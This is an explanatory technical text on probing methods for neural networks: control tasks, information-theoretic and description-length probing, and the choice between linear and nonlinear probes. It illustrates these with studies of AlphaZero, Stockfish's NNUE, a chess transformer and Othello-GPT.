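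Control tasks measure only memorising, but a tree can also learn general truths about chess, such as that attacks are worth more with queens on the board. Random labels contain no such truths, so control tasks cannot measure how readily a model learns them. Measuring that requires changing the target instead of the labels.

### Untrained networks, early checkpoints and other evaluators

An untrained network's score for a position depends on the board, but in ways that have nothing to do with good play. The researcher can standardise these scores, since their range may be tiny, then fit both the weighted sum and the trees to them and compare the R² values. If the trees beat the weighted sum by the same margin as they do on a trained network, their advantage probably comes from how well the labels identify positions and from the general shape of neural network functions.

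An untrained network is also a baseline for concept probes. Hewitt and Liang put a layer with random weights on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe on that layer tagged 96.3% of words correctly, against 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer. By accuracy alone, the trained layer looks almost useless. But selectivity was 20.6 for the random layer and 31.4 for the trained one, so the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising words. The same baseline is easy to run on chess networks, though it did not help for NNUE.

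Early checkpoints are more informative than untrained networks because they have learned some chess and got some of it wrong. In Kramnik's review of AlphaZero's games, the version at 32,000 training steps seemed to underestimate the attacks and sacrifices of the version at 64,000 and to overestimate its own attacks. Such mistakes are useful for testing a regression because a tree that has only learned good chess will not reproduce them. If trees fitted to the earlier version's scores misjudge attacks in new positions the same way the network does, they are following the network. McGrath and colleagues already fit a weighted sum to many checkpoints, and adding trees at each one would take little extra work.

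The most demanding control targets are the scores of other strong evaluators. If an interaction between two concepts fits every good evaluator, it is a fact about chess. AlphaZero's score will contain it too, because a network without it would be weaker. The regression therefore describes the network's behavior correctly, but it doesn't show that the network combines the two concepts the way the regression does.

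To find out how much of the trees' gain over a weighted sum is specific to one network, a researcher can train the same kind of trees on a second evaluator's scores and use them to predict the first one's. In an invented example, a weighted sum predicts AlphaZero's scores with an R² of 0.55, and trees reach 0.75. Trees trained on Leela's scores, with a fitted curve to convert between the two scales, predict AlphaZero's scores with an R² of 0.72. So 0.17 of the trees' gain of 0.20 comes from patterns that the two networks share, and 0.03 from patterns particular to AlphaZero.

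Another option is to fit the difference between two evaluators' scores. If both evaluators score an attack 0.30 higher with queens on the board, that interaction cancels out. If one scores it 0.30 higher and the other 0.10 higher, an interaction of 0.20 remains for the regression to fit. The scores must first be on the same scale, or differences between the link functions will produce false interactions.

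Suitable second targets include another network's direct score, a long Stockfish search and game results. These are not fully independent, because two networks trained on the same games can share mistakes, and their agreement would then make a quirk of the training data look like a fact about chess. Game results avoid this problem, but they are so noisy that fitting them requires many more positions.

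### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex.

They define the goal of probing as measuring mutual information. Let T be the label and R the network's representation. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits needed to specify the label, and H(T | R) is the number still needed by someone who knows R. The mutual information is the difference:

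I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody knows H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's average loss in bits gives an upper limit on it. The loss equals H(T | R) plus a gap that measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. The gap is never negative, so a probe never overestimates the information in R, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task is a false choice, because a probe can learn the task from R only if R contains the information.

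Pimentel and colleagues extend this argument by noting that a language model almost certainly gives different numbers for any two different sentences, so in principle someone could recover the sentence from the numbers. The numbers therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would reveal something about language, such as how often a word's part of speech depends on its context, but nothing about the representation.

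In chess, a perfect probe would predict every concept label with an R² of 1 from any layer that still distinguishes every position, whether or not the network was trained. We would also learn nothing about chess from the probe, because a person had already written the rule that assigns the labels.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model that takes the whole sentence into account, with fastText, which gives each word the same numbers everywhere. For each estimate they trained 50 deep probes and kept the best. On parts of speech, BERT was ahead in only five of eleven languages, by at most 8.8% of the label's entropy, and in Turkish it was 4.2% behind. In theory BERT cannot be behind, because its numbers also identify the word, but the probes couldn't extract everything from a limited amount of data. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a representation can make information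 easier to extract, and they ask researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously.

They also object to control tasks themselves, because the ideal solution to the random-tag task is a lookup table that returns a known word's tag and guesses the most common tag for any other word. Choosing the probe with the highest selectivity therefore favors probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves a great deal of memorising. In chess, similarly, a king and two knights cannot force checkmate against a lone king, and a model has to learn this as an exception. A regression designed to be bad at memorising random values for material balances would also be bad at learning that exception.

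Pimentel and colleagues also disagree with Hewitt and Liang about errors. The multilayer probe often labelled company names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as containing a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the multilayer probe combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name, a combination that may not exist in ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more complex probes were more accurate overall, so a researcher who relies on the simpler ones will be misled more often. Both points can be true, because Hewitt and Liang's is about what could go wrong in a study of how the network combines features, while Pimentel and colleagues' is about how much information is there.

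The same division applies to value regressions. A researcher who wants to know how much of a network's score a set of labels determines should use the most accurate model available. A more accurate model brings R² closer to the maximum that the labels allow, just as a better probe gives a closer estimate of the mutual information. But the researcher cannot use that model to learn whether the network itself combines the labels in a certain way, because the model was chosen only for its accuracy.

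### Usable information

One way to define ease of extraction is to fix a family of models and measure how much the input helps the best one predict the label. For a numerical label and squared error, this improvement, as a share of the label's variance, is the best model's R². Pimentel and colleagues claim that nobody had tried to formalise ease of extraction, with the possible exception of Xu and colleagues (2020), who proposed a theory of usable information under computational constraints.

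The R² of the best weighted sum and the R² of the best trees of depth three are then both correct measurements, each for a different family of functions. A network layer can add usable information for a restricted family, but never for one that contains every possible function. For example, a weighted sum cannot multiply White's material lead by the side to move to get the mover's lead, but it can use the mover's lead once a layer has computed it. McGrath and colleagues take the same view of AlphaZero's layers.

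The difficulty is choosing the family of probes. For a concept probe, a sensible candidate is the family that matches the next part of the network. Pimentel and colleagues cite an earlier argument that simple probes can show whether later parts of a model could easily use the information. A probe on AlphaZero's last block could therefore have the same form as the value head, because the value head could also extract anything that such a probe can.

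In a value regression, nothing in AlphaZero's design determines whether weighted sums, pairwise terms or deep trees are the right family, because no part of the network takes Stockfish's number for a concept such as king safety as an input. The argument that a simple model matches what the network can use therefore does not apply. The reasons to start with a weighted sum are weaker and more practical: it is easy to read and has little capacity to learn chess. Reporting R² for a range of families, from the weighted sum upward, is more informative than reporting it for any one of them.

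### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine accuracy and effort in one number. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the network's representations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, because a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message must also give him the information he needs to reconstruct it.

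The easier of their two methods, the online code, pays for the probe gradually. Alice sends a small first block of labels without any model. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K possible labels and n₁ of them in the first block, the total is

code length = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

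where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the next block's labels. A probe that learns from few examples produces a short code. One that needs the whole dataset pays for poor predictions on the early blocks. The other method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly, and weights that need little precision cost fewer bits.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Accuracy is measured on the test set. Code lengths are for the online code and are given in thousands of bits.

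| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. The variational code, which prunes units that contribute little, also kept a larger probe for the random tags. On ELMo's first layer, it kept 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs on the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Code length also separated trained from random networks more clearly. On a larger tagging dataset, accuracy was 97.8% for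 ELMo's first layer and 95.7% for a random version of it, while the codes were 192,000 and 294,000 bits.

McGrath and colleagues list description-length probing among the methods that might improve on their own sparse probes. Voita and Titov's formulas assume a fixed set of classes, so a chess score needs an adaptation. The simplest is to divide the score into intervals and treat each interval as a class. Alternatively, if the errors roughly follow a bell curve, a model with a given R² saves

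½ log₂ [1 / (1 − R²)]

bits per position compared with always predicting the mean. An R² of 0.55 saves 0.58 bits and an R² of 0.75 saves exactly 1.

Suppose a weighted sum reaches an R² of 0.55 from the start, and trees need far more data to reach 0.75. The trees' R² values in this table are invented, and each comes from a model trained on all the earlier positions.

| Block of positions | Trees' R² | Bits saved by trees | Bits saved by weighted sum |
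|---|---|---|---|
| First 6,250 | no model yet | 0 | 0 |
| Next 6,250 | 0.40 | 2,300 | 3,600 |
| Next 12,500 | 0.52 | 6,600 | 7,200 |
| Next 25,000 | 0.64 | 18,400 | 14,400 |
| Last 50,000 | 0.72 | 45,900 | 28,800 |
| Total | | 73,200 | 54,000 |

The trees still lead by about 19,000 bits. Their lead would have been about 40,000 bits if they had reached 0.75 from the start, so counting what they had to learn cuts it by about half.

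Description length is better than the final R² for detecting a probe that memorises, because memorising takes many examples. It is less useful for detecting a probe that has learned chess itself. A simple chess rule also takes few examples to learn and few bits to encode, so a short code doesn't show whether the regularity comes from the network or from the game.

### Whether a control task measures only the probe

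Hewitt and Liang assume that only the probe can learn random labels, which would make the control score a measure of the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) report a result in *Probing via Prompting* that this assumption cannot explain.

They tested GPT-2, a language model, with two ordinary probes and with their own method, which adds a trained prefix to the model's input and has the model itself produce the answer. They ran each method on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The figures are accuracies at identifying parts of speech.

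| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

The prefix is the least selective of the three methods on the control task, with a selectivity of 19.80 points against 24.43 and 40.81 for the other two. But the test on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights suggests that the prefix learns the least by itself, since it barely beats the 12.58% that comes from always choosing the most common tag. All three methods also did much worse on the random tags when GPT-2 had random weights, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe.

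The prefix is an unusual case because it works through the network's own layers, and random layers limit what it can do. But the two ordinary probes changed in the same direction. In chess, a trained network may group positions by pawn structure because structure matters for the evaluation. Random labels on pawn skeletons would then be easier to learn from its activations than from an untrained network's, and low selectivity would partly reflect something the network has learned. Running the control with two or three unrelated features, and on an untrained copy of the network, would show how much the score depends on the choice of feature. Value regressions have a milder version of the problem, because their inputs don't come from the network but the control score still depends on how the made-up labels divide up positions.

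Pimentel and colleagues had proposed a different control, which keeps the real labels but reduces the representation, for example to the word's identity. The researcher then measures how much more the full representation reveals about the labels. For chess, that would mean comparing a probe on the activations with a probe given only the piece counts. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) reports, from both theory and experiment, that controlling the labels and controlling the representation are equivalent if the control is random. It recommends choosing probes by comparison with a control instead of by raw loss. This removes much of Pimentel and colleagues' disagreement with Hewitt and Liang over method, but doesn't undermine their preference for complex probes.

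### What a positive result means

As of 2026, researchers still prefer simple probes, though the case for them is more modest than the claim that they reveal the truth about a network. A positive result from a more expressive probe is weaker evidence about the network, because the probe itself may have learned to compute the concept.

If a chess network computes knight forks in its twelfth layer, a linear probe would start to detect them at about that layer. A large multilayer probe might compute them itself from the activations of the third layer. Those activations contain enough information to identify forks, but a researcher who used only that probe would place the network's computation nine layers too early. A linear probe can also mislead, by detecting something that merely tends to accompany forks.

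Similarly, in value regressions, the claim that a good fit supports depends on how expressive the probe is. If a weighted sum of concepts predicts the score well, the score is nearly linear in those concepts. If only deep trees predict it well, the concept labels contain enough information to reproduce the score, but the trees had to learn how to calculate it from them.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise care about what to conclude from finding information in a network. Nagar and Tan's work on tic-tac-toe models gives an example. They showed the models boards that can never arise in a legal game. Probes separated these from legal boards perfectly at every layer, yet the models responded to the impossible boards with ordinary moves, just as they did to legal ones.

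## What linear and nonlinear probes found inside chess networks

Researchers have trained concept probes on AlphaZero, Stockfish's NNUE network and a transformer that plays chess without search. The NNUE and transformer studies each fitted both linear and nonlinear probes to the same network. On NNUE, a small neural probe's accuracy tracked a concept's importance slightly better than a linear probe's did. On the transformer, a neural probe did worse than two linear probes on every concept. Neither gap is good evidence about how the networks store concepts. In other cases, a linear probe failed because of its sparsity penalty or because the labels used the wrong player's point of view.

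### AlphaZero, block by block

McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe for each concept after each of AlphaZero's 20 blocks, at many points in training. One concept was Stockfish 8's entire evaluation. From 64,000 training steps on, a weighted sum of the activations after ten blocks predicted that evaluation with an R² above 0.75. Accuracy was very low before 16,000 steps and stopped rising at about 128,000. A second training run gave similar results.

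A good part of that 0.75 may be easy to get, because material alone accounted for 0.573 of the variance in Stockfish 14.1's handcrafted evaluation on a different set of positions. A probe could therefore reach 0.75 by predicting material almost perfectly and the rest of the evaluation rather poorly.

Probe accuracy for checks, captures of the queen and Stockfish's threats score rose over the early blocks. Each convolution in AlphaZero combines only neighboring squares, so the network needs several blocks to carry information about a bishop's attack across the board. McGrath and colleagues broke down the first block's activations into recurring patterns and found that those for diagonal moves covered three squares at most. A probe on an early block can thus detect captures by nearby pieces only. Accuracy for a mate threat, meaning that the opponent could give checkmate if the side to move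 passed, kept rising through the whole network. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead without any search.

By contrast, in well-trained networks, probe accuracy for threats, imbalance and Stockfish's material score peaked in an early block and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use these quantities in later calculations and then discard them, or may keep them in a nonlinear form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

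The last block is unlikely to have lost all information about imbalance, because the label depends only on which pieces are on the board, and the policy head still needs the pieces' locations to favor legal moves. A sufficiently expressive probe could therefore compute imbalance from the last block, whether or not AlphaZero kept a separate imbalance score.

A nonlinear probe on the last block would thus probably succeed under both explanations. It would need the same comparison with the raw input that McGrath and colleagues made for their linear probes. They did not fit any nonlinear probes, so the cause of the drop is still unknown.

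### What the sparsity penalty hides

McGrath and colleagues trained their probes for numerical labels by minimizing

mean squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights + |b|)

where b is the constant and λ is 0.003, 0.006 or 0.01, whichever did best on validation positions. The penalty prevents overfitting, but it can also hide information that a weighted sum could use.

For example, a probe could predict each player's simple material count from every block, and even from the raw input. The difference between the two counts is therefore also a weighted sum of the input, because one set of weights can be subtracted from the other. Yet the probes could predict the difference only after AlphaZero had trained, and better in later blocks. This is probably because material is nearly level in most positions from human games, so the difference varies much less than either count, and the penalty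 for using many weights outweighs the small reduction in error. After training, the network contains a more compact version of the difference, so the probe needs fewer weights to predict it.

The same problem affects their example of 64 activations that mark where a queen can be captured. Invented figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose each activation is 1 if the queen can be captured on its square and 0 otherwise, and the label is 1 if the queen can be captured anywhere. The queen can be captured in half of all positions, on one of ten common squares in 40% of positions (4% for each square) and on one of fifty rarer squares in another 10% (0.2% for each).

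A weighted sum with a weight of 1 on every square predicts the label perfectly. But with λ = 0.01, giving a rare square a weight adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error, so all fifty rare squares get a weight of zero. The ten common squares get weights of 0.63, and the constant is 0.24. The probe therefore predicts 0.87 for a capture on a common square and 0.24 for a capture on a rare one, the same as for no capture. Its R² is 0.63, although the network represents the concept completely and linearly.

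A small neural network without such a penalty would score close to 1 on the same activations, and a researcher might conclude that the representation is nonlinear. A linear probe with a ridge penalty would avoid this mistake, because penalizing the squares of the weights shrinks them without setting them exactly to zero. Another linear option is to add up the 64 activations first and give the total a single weight. A nonlinear probe should therefore count as evidence of a nonlinear representation only if it beats the best of several linear probes trained with different penalties.

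McGrath and colleagues suspect that sparsity also explains part of their poor results for pawns. Concepts with low accuracy disproportionately involved pawns, and a position usually has more pawns than other pieces, so a probe needs more weights to cover them. They couldn't rule out that AlphaZero represents these concepts badly.

### Twelve positions with a queen to take

A probe can also make errors because the network's assessment of a position differs from the label. McGrath and colleagues examined this for Stockfish's total score, using the probe on the tenth block of the fully trained network. They selected test positions whose squared error was above the 99.95th percentile, about 15 of the 30,000. In 12 of them the probe predicted a score more favorable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

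They attribute the pattern to how the two engines search. Stockfish searches further when captures are available, so its evaluation function does not have to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to score the position as it stands. In many of these positions the players were in the middle of trading queens, which is when the two evaluations differ most.

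The same positions lay close together when McGrath and colleagues mapped the activations onto a plane with t-SNE, which places similar activations near each other. Other positions with extreme Stockfish scores formed clusters without any of these errors. This clustering makes it less likely that the errors are random noise in the fit. They report that this was the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint they tried, and that they did not tune the cutoff. Still, 12 positions from one probe cannot show how much of the remaining quarter of the variance comes from such disagreements.

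The outliers complicate any comparison with a nonlinear probe. To predict Stockfish's score in these positions, a more powerful probe would have to detect that a queen capture is pending and subtract the value of that capture. Its R² would rise, but only by undoing something AlphaZero had computed. A higher R² on a label that includes another engine's judgment therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the probe describes the network more faithfully. This problem does not arise for labels that involve no judgment, such as whether the queen can be taken.

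### Linear probes on Stockfish's network

Besides its value regressions, *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* fitted ridge probes to NNUE in Stockfish 14.1. Pálsson and Björnsson probed the encoded input and the output of the first layer, using scores from the handcrafted evaluation as labels. Every concept was easier to predict from the first layer's output than from the input. Accuracy became more than four times as high for "winnable" but barely changed for "space". In their value regression, "winnable" had the second-largest share and "space" one of the smallest, so they saw a match between what the network represents and what matters for its score.

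The rise in accuracy after the first layer needs a different explanation if that layer is purely linear. Any weighted sum of its outputs is also a weighted sum of the input, so the layer cannot make anything linearly predictable that wasn't already. One possible explanation is that the activations include the clipping that follows the layer, which is nonlinear. Another is that the input has so many entries that a ridge probe fitted to 100,000 positions estimates its weights badly, and the first layer gives it fewer and better inputs. In that case, more training positions would narrow the gap, but Pálsson and Björnsson do not report how accuracy changes with sample size.

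They also fitted separate probes for each of the eight piece-count ranges that NNUE handles with different sub-networks. Probes for "winnable" and passed pawns became more accurate as pieces left the board, and material was easy to predict throughout. King safety and threats were generally hard to predict, though less so early in the game. Fitting separate weights for each range gives a linear probe a simple interaction with the stage of the game.

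The 2023 study did not use nonlinear probes. Pálsson and Björnsson noted that a network as small as NNUE compresses its information so much that a linear probe may have trouble separating concepts, and they tested this idea the following year.

### A compressed board

Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, began with an autoencoder built for the test. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Theirs took a chess board as 768 numbers, one for each combination of square, piece type and color. It passed them through layers of 1,024 and 64 units to a layer of 32, then back through layers of 64 and 1,024 units to an output of 768.

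The reconstructed board is calculated from the 32 numbers alone, so any concept that a probe can predict from the reconstruction must also be present in those numbers, though perhaps in a form that is harder to use. Probing the reconstruction gives a lower limit on the information in the compressed layer.

Pálsson and Björnsson probed both layers during training for whether White has a queen and whether a white queen stands on d1, its starting square. On the reconstruction, accuracy kept rising or reached 100%. On the compressed layer, the accuracy of the linear (ridge) probe leveled off and then fell, while that of a neural probe with hidden layers of 100 and 10 units followed the trend on the reconstruction much more closely. The linear probe alone would have suggested that the autoencoder was losing information about the queen, when it was actually getting better at storing it.

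The size of the layers helps explain the failure. Weighted sums of 32 numbers can exactly recover at most 32 independent quantities, and the board has 768 entries. An autoencoder that stores nearly the whole board in 32 numbers therefore has to rely on its nonlinear layers to reconstruct it. Training optimizes the code only for reconstruction by those layers, so a weighted sum of the code need not reveal whether White has a queen.

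Pálsson and Björnsson report that the reconstruction was 99.73% accurate. If this counts all 768 outputs, an average board has about two wrong entries, which could be one piece on the wrong square. These errors don't affect the argument, which depends only on what the probes could predict from the reconstruction.

It is less certain that this lesson applies to NNUE. The paper itself describes the experiment as somewhat contrived. An autoencoder must keep every detail of the board, while an evaluation network needs only the details that help it predict a score. But NNUE does compress sharply after its first layer, so a failed linear probe on one of its narrow layers is weak evidence that the concept is missing.

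### Removing concepts from the training data

Pálsson and Björnsson then used Stockfish 15.1 to test whether probe accuracy indicates how much a concept matters to the network. They trained three kinds of probe on one million positions from games on the chess site Lichess: ridge, boosted trees with default settings, and the small neural network from the autoencoder test. They probed NNUE after its second layer because they reasoned that a probe after the first layer could still get most of its information directly from the input, and that later the computation splits by the number of pieces.

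To measure importance, they retrained NNUE from scratch six times, each time removing every training position in which one particular concept was true. This never removed more than 14% of the data. Each retrained network then played 9,000 games against a network trained on all the data, 3,000 at each of three search depths (14, 15 and 16). They used the loss in Elo, the usual rating scale for playing strength, as the measure.

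| Concept removed from training | Score against the regular network | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.51% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 46.91% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 48.33% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 48.57% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colors | 49.04% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
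| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 49.74% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The order mostly agrees with chess books, which value the bishop pair highly and the knight pair much less. Pálsson and Björnsson made up the pawn concept, expecting it to be irrelevant, and its loss is within the margin of error.

They also checked that the removals had the intended effect by regressing each network's score on piece counts. The network that had never trained on a one-sided bishop pair gave the second bishop too little value, and the one without the knight pair gave the second knight too much. Removing the rook pair hardly changed the value of the second rook. The network that had never trained on positions where only one side had a queen valued the queen only about half a pawn less than the others did, presumably because it inferred the value from other positions, such as those where one side had promoted a second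 queen. Removing the positions therefore erased only part of the network's knowledge of a concept, so the Elo loss probably understates how much the concept matters.

The measure has other weaknesses. Removing the positions that contain a rare concept lowers Elo only slightly, even if the concept decides the games in which it appears. Removing positions also removes whatever else they have in common, and Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that this could harm the network in ways unrelated to the concept.

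### Accuracy and importance

Probe accuracy was only loosely related to importance. All three probes were most accurate on the queen and least accurate on the five dark-square pawns. But their accuracy was nearly identical for the bishop pair and the knight pair, even though removing the bishop pair lowered Elo more than twice as much as removing the knight pair.

The retrained networks show that probe accuracy can mislead. For the less important concepts, probes did about as well on the network that had never trained on the concept as on the regular one. A probe can detect that only one side has two knights because the activations still contain information about the pieces, even if the network has learned nothing about knight pairs. For the queen and the bishop pair, accuracy was noticeably lower on the networks trained without them.

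This suggested using the drop in accuracy as an indicator. In the table, "accuracy" is the probe's accuracy on the regular network, and "drop" is how much lower that accuracy was on the network trained without the concept. Correlations are with the Elo loss. The errors come from predicting each concept's Elo loss with a line fitted to the other five concepts.

| Probe | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, drop | Error, accuracy | Error, drop |
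|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.69 | 0.83 | 9.61 Elo | 5.68 Elo |
| Boosted trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 9.77 Elo | 5.83 Elo |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 8.84 Elo | 3.68 Elo |

Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network lowered the correlations slightly, to 0.64, 0.67 and 0.72 for the three probes in the same order.

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that researchers should use more complex probes and, where they can retrain the network, look at the drop. The evidence for complex probes is weak. The boosted trees are also nonlinear, but their accuracy correlates with importance no better than the ridge probe's. Only the neural network probe does better, by 0.04, which means very little with six concepts.

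Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), gives an estimate of the uncertainty in these correlations. The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3) for n data points, or 0.58 for six concepts. The ridge probe's r = 0.69 gives z = 0.85, with a 95% interval from −0.28 to 1.98. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from −0.28 to 0.96. The neural probe's r = 0.73 has a similar interval, from −0.20 to 0.97.

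The evidence for a correlation with the drop is stronger. The interval is 0.06 to 0.98 for the ridge probe and 0.43 to 0.99 for the neural one, so a positive relationship is likely. But these intervals assume that the six concepts are a random sample, and Pálsson and Björnsson deliberately chose concepts that ranged from essential to irrelevant, which tends to raise a correlation. The intervals also don't show whether the neural probe's 0.92 is better than the ridge probe's 0.83, because both figures come from the same six concepts. Testing that would require the accuracies for each concept, and preferably several dozen concepts.

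Guessing that each concept's Elo loss equals the average of the other five gives a mean prediction error of 10.2 Elo. The ridge probe's accuracy reduced this error by 0.6 Elo and the neural probe's by 1.3, so accuracy alone barely helped predict importance. The neural probe's drop reduced the error by almost two thirds.

Even so, the drop is of limited practical use as a measure of a concept's importance. To calculate it, a researcher has to retrain the network without the concept, and can then measure the Elo loss directly by playing games. The drop is mainly useful as a check on probing. It shows that a probe's accuracy partly reflects what the network learned, but that much of the accuracy comes from elsewhere.

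### A transformer and shuffled starting positions

The other comparison of linear and nonlinear probes gives the opposite ranking. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at about 2,750 Elo without search. It takes a position written as text and a candidate move, and outputs move probabilities instead of a single value for the position. Each of its 18 layers has 79 tokens of 1,024 activations.

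Lomasov and colleagues took their six concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the center, from the Strategic Test Suite, which contains 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by theme. These labels are human judgments about what a position illustrates, unlike the fixed rules used for AlphaZero and Stockfish. They added 240 positions of their own, 40 per concept, from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start of the game. Memorized openings are useless in Chess960, but the strategic ideas still apply.

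They compared three probes:

- The concept vector is a sparse set of weights that should give a higher sum for a position with the concept than for one without it.
- Logistic regression also learns sparse weights, but it classifies each position separately.
- The neural probe takes the activations of all 79 tokens, while both linear probes use only the token for the chosen move.

This table averages their published accuracies over the six concepts.

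| Training and test positions | Concept vector | Logistic regression | Neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess for both | 82.1% | 76.5% | 62.5% |
| Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | 73.9% | 69.3% | 55.1% |
| Both kinds combined | 82.8% | 75.4% | 64.1% |
| Chess960 for both | 72.0% | 65.3% | 59.5% |

The concept vector scored highest and the neural probe lowest in all 24 combinations of concept and dataset. These results do not show that the concepts are linear, because the neural probe cannot represent interactions between activations. It first combines the 79 tokens using one set of token weights, which is the same for all 1,024 activations. It then clips each of the 1,024 results at zero and adds them up with a second set of weights. Because it clips each result before combining it with the others, it can only model a nonlinear effect of each activation separately.

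The neural probe could also reproduce the logistic regression almost exactly by putting all its token weight on the move token and adding constants large enough that nothing gets clipped. Its 14-point lower accuracy must therefore come from the fitting, for example from the penalty (which also applies to those constants) or from too few positions.

The gap between the two linear probes may also be an artifact. The concept vector's training objective compares pairs of positions. If Lomasov and colleagues measured its accuracy as the share of pairs in the right order, the two probes' figures are not comparable, because ordering a pair is easier than classifying one position. If the sums for positions with and without the concept follow two bell curves of equal width, ordering 82.1% of pairs correctly corresponds to classifying 74% of single positions correctly, slightly below the logistic regression's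 76.5%.

All three probes lost accuracy on Chess960. Lomasov and colleagues describe the loss as 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns, but in their table the average loss is 7.6 percentage points and the largest is 11.7. Even when a concept is tested on all 240 Chess960 positions, the standard error is about 3 points, so some of the smaller drops could be chance. The network and the probes were both trained on standard positions, so the drop has at least two possible causes. The network plays Chess960 at close to amateur level, which suggests that its activations are less informative there, but the probes' weights may also transfer poorly. Training the probes on Chess960 alone does not separate these causes, because 240 positions are very few for a probe with more than 1,000 weights.

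The trend by depth looks more solid. Accuracy was highest in layers 2 to 5, at around 80–85% for the concept vector, and fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. The fall appeared with all three probes and resembles the late drop for threats and imbalance in AlphaZero. Lomasov and colleagues interpret it as a drift away from human concepts. As with AlphaZero, however, the concepts may still be present but no longer linearly readable, because none of the three probes could have recovered a concept that depends on a combination of activations. Lomasov and colleagues report no control task, so it is unclear how much of the early accuracy comes from recognizable opening structures.

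### Black and White, or mine and theirs

A well-documented case of a representation that seemed nonlinear but turned out to be linear comes from the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs, and a disc caught between two of the opponent's discs changes color. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes the history of Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only to predict the next legal move from the moves so far. Its original developers could reconstruct the board from its activations with nonlinear probes. Neel Nanda later showed that a linear probe was enough if the labels described each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

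Du and colleagues trained their own eight-layer version with three sets of linear probes, one each for empty squares, the mover's discs and the opponent's discs. The probes' accuracy rose with depth in both training runs they tested.

The relabeling works for the same reason as measuring a material lead from the mover's side: a weighted sum cannot multiply a quantity by whose turn it is. A very small neural network can do so, however. Suppose x is any quantity measured from the mover's side and never larger than M in size, and s is 1 when White is to move and −1 when Black is. The same quantity from White's side is

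s·x = max(0, x + M·s) + max(0, −x − M·s) − M

This takes two hidden units. So if a network stores x but the researcher uses White's point of view, a linear probe can fail while a tiny neural probe succeeds perfectly.

Control tasks would not catch this mistake. A neural probe with two hidden units can memorize almost nothing, so it would have high selectivity and look like reliable evidence of a nonlinear representation. A direct check is to split the data by whose turn it is and fit a linear probe to each half. Within each half, s is constant, so the product becomes a weighted sum. If the neural probe no longer does better than the linear probes, its earlier advantage came from the labels.

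The same problem arises in chess, because Stockfish 8 scores a position from White's side and AlphaZero from the mover's. McGrath and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how they handled this. In the caption to their list of concepts, they say they relabeled the sides as "mine" and "opponent" to match the network, but in a footnote to the value regression they still define the total as the difference between White and Black. Their results support the caption. A linear probe reached an R² of 0.75, which would be possible with labels from White's side only if AlphaZero also calculated Stockfish-like scores from that side, and its training gave it no reason to.

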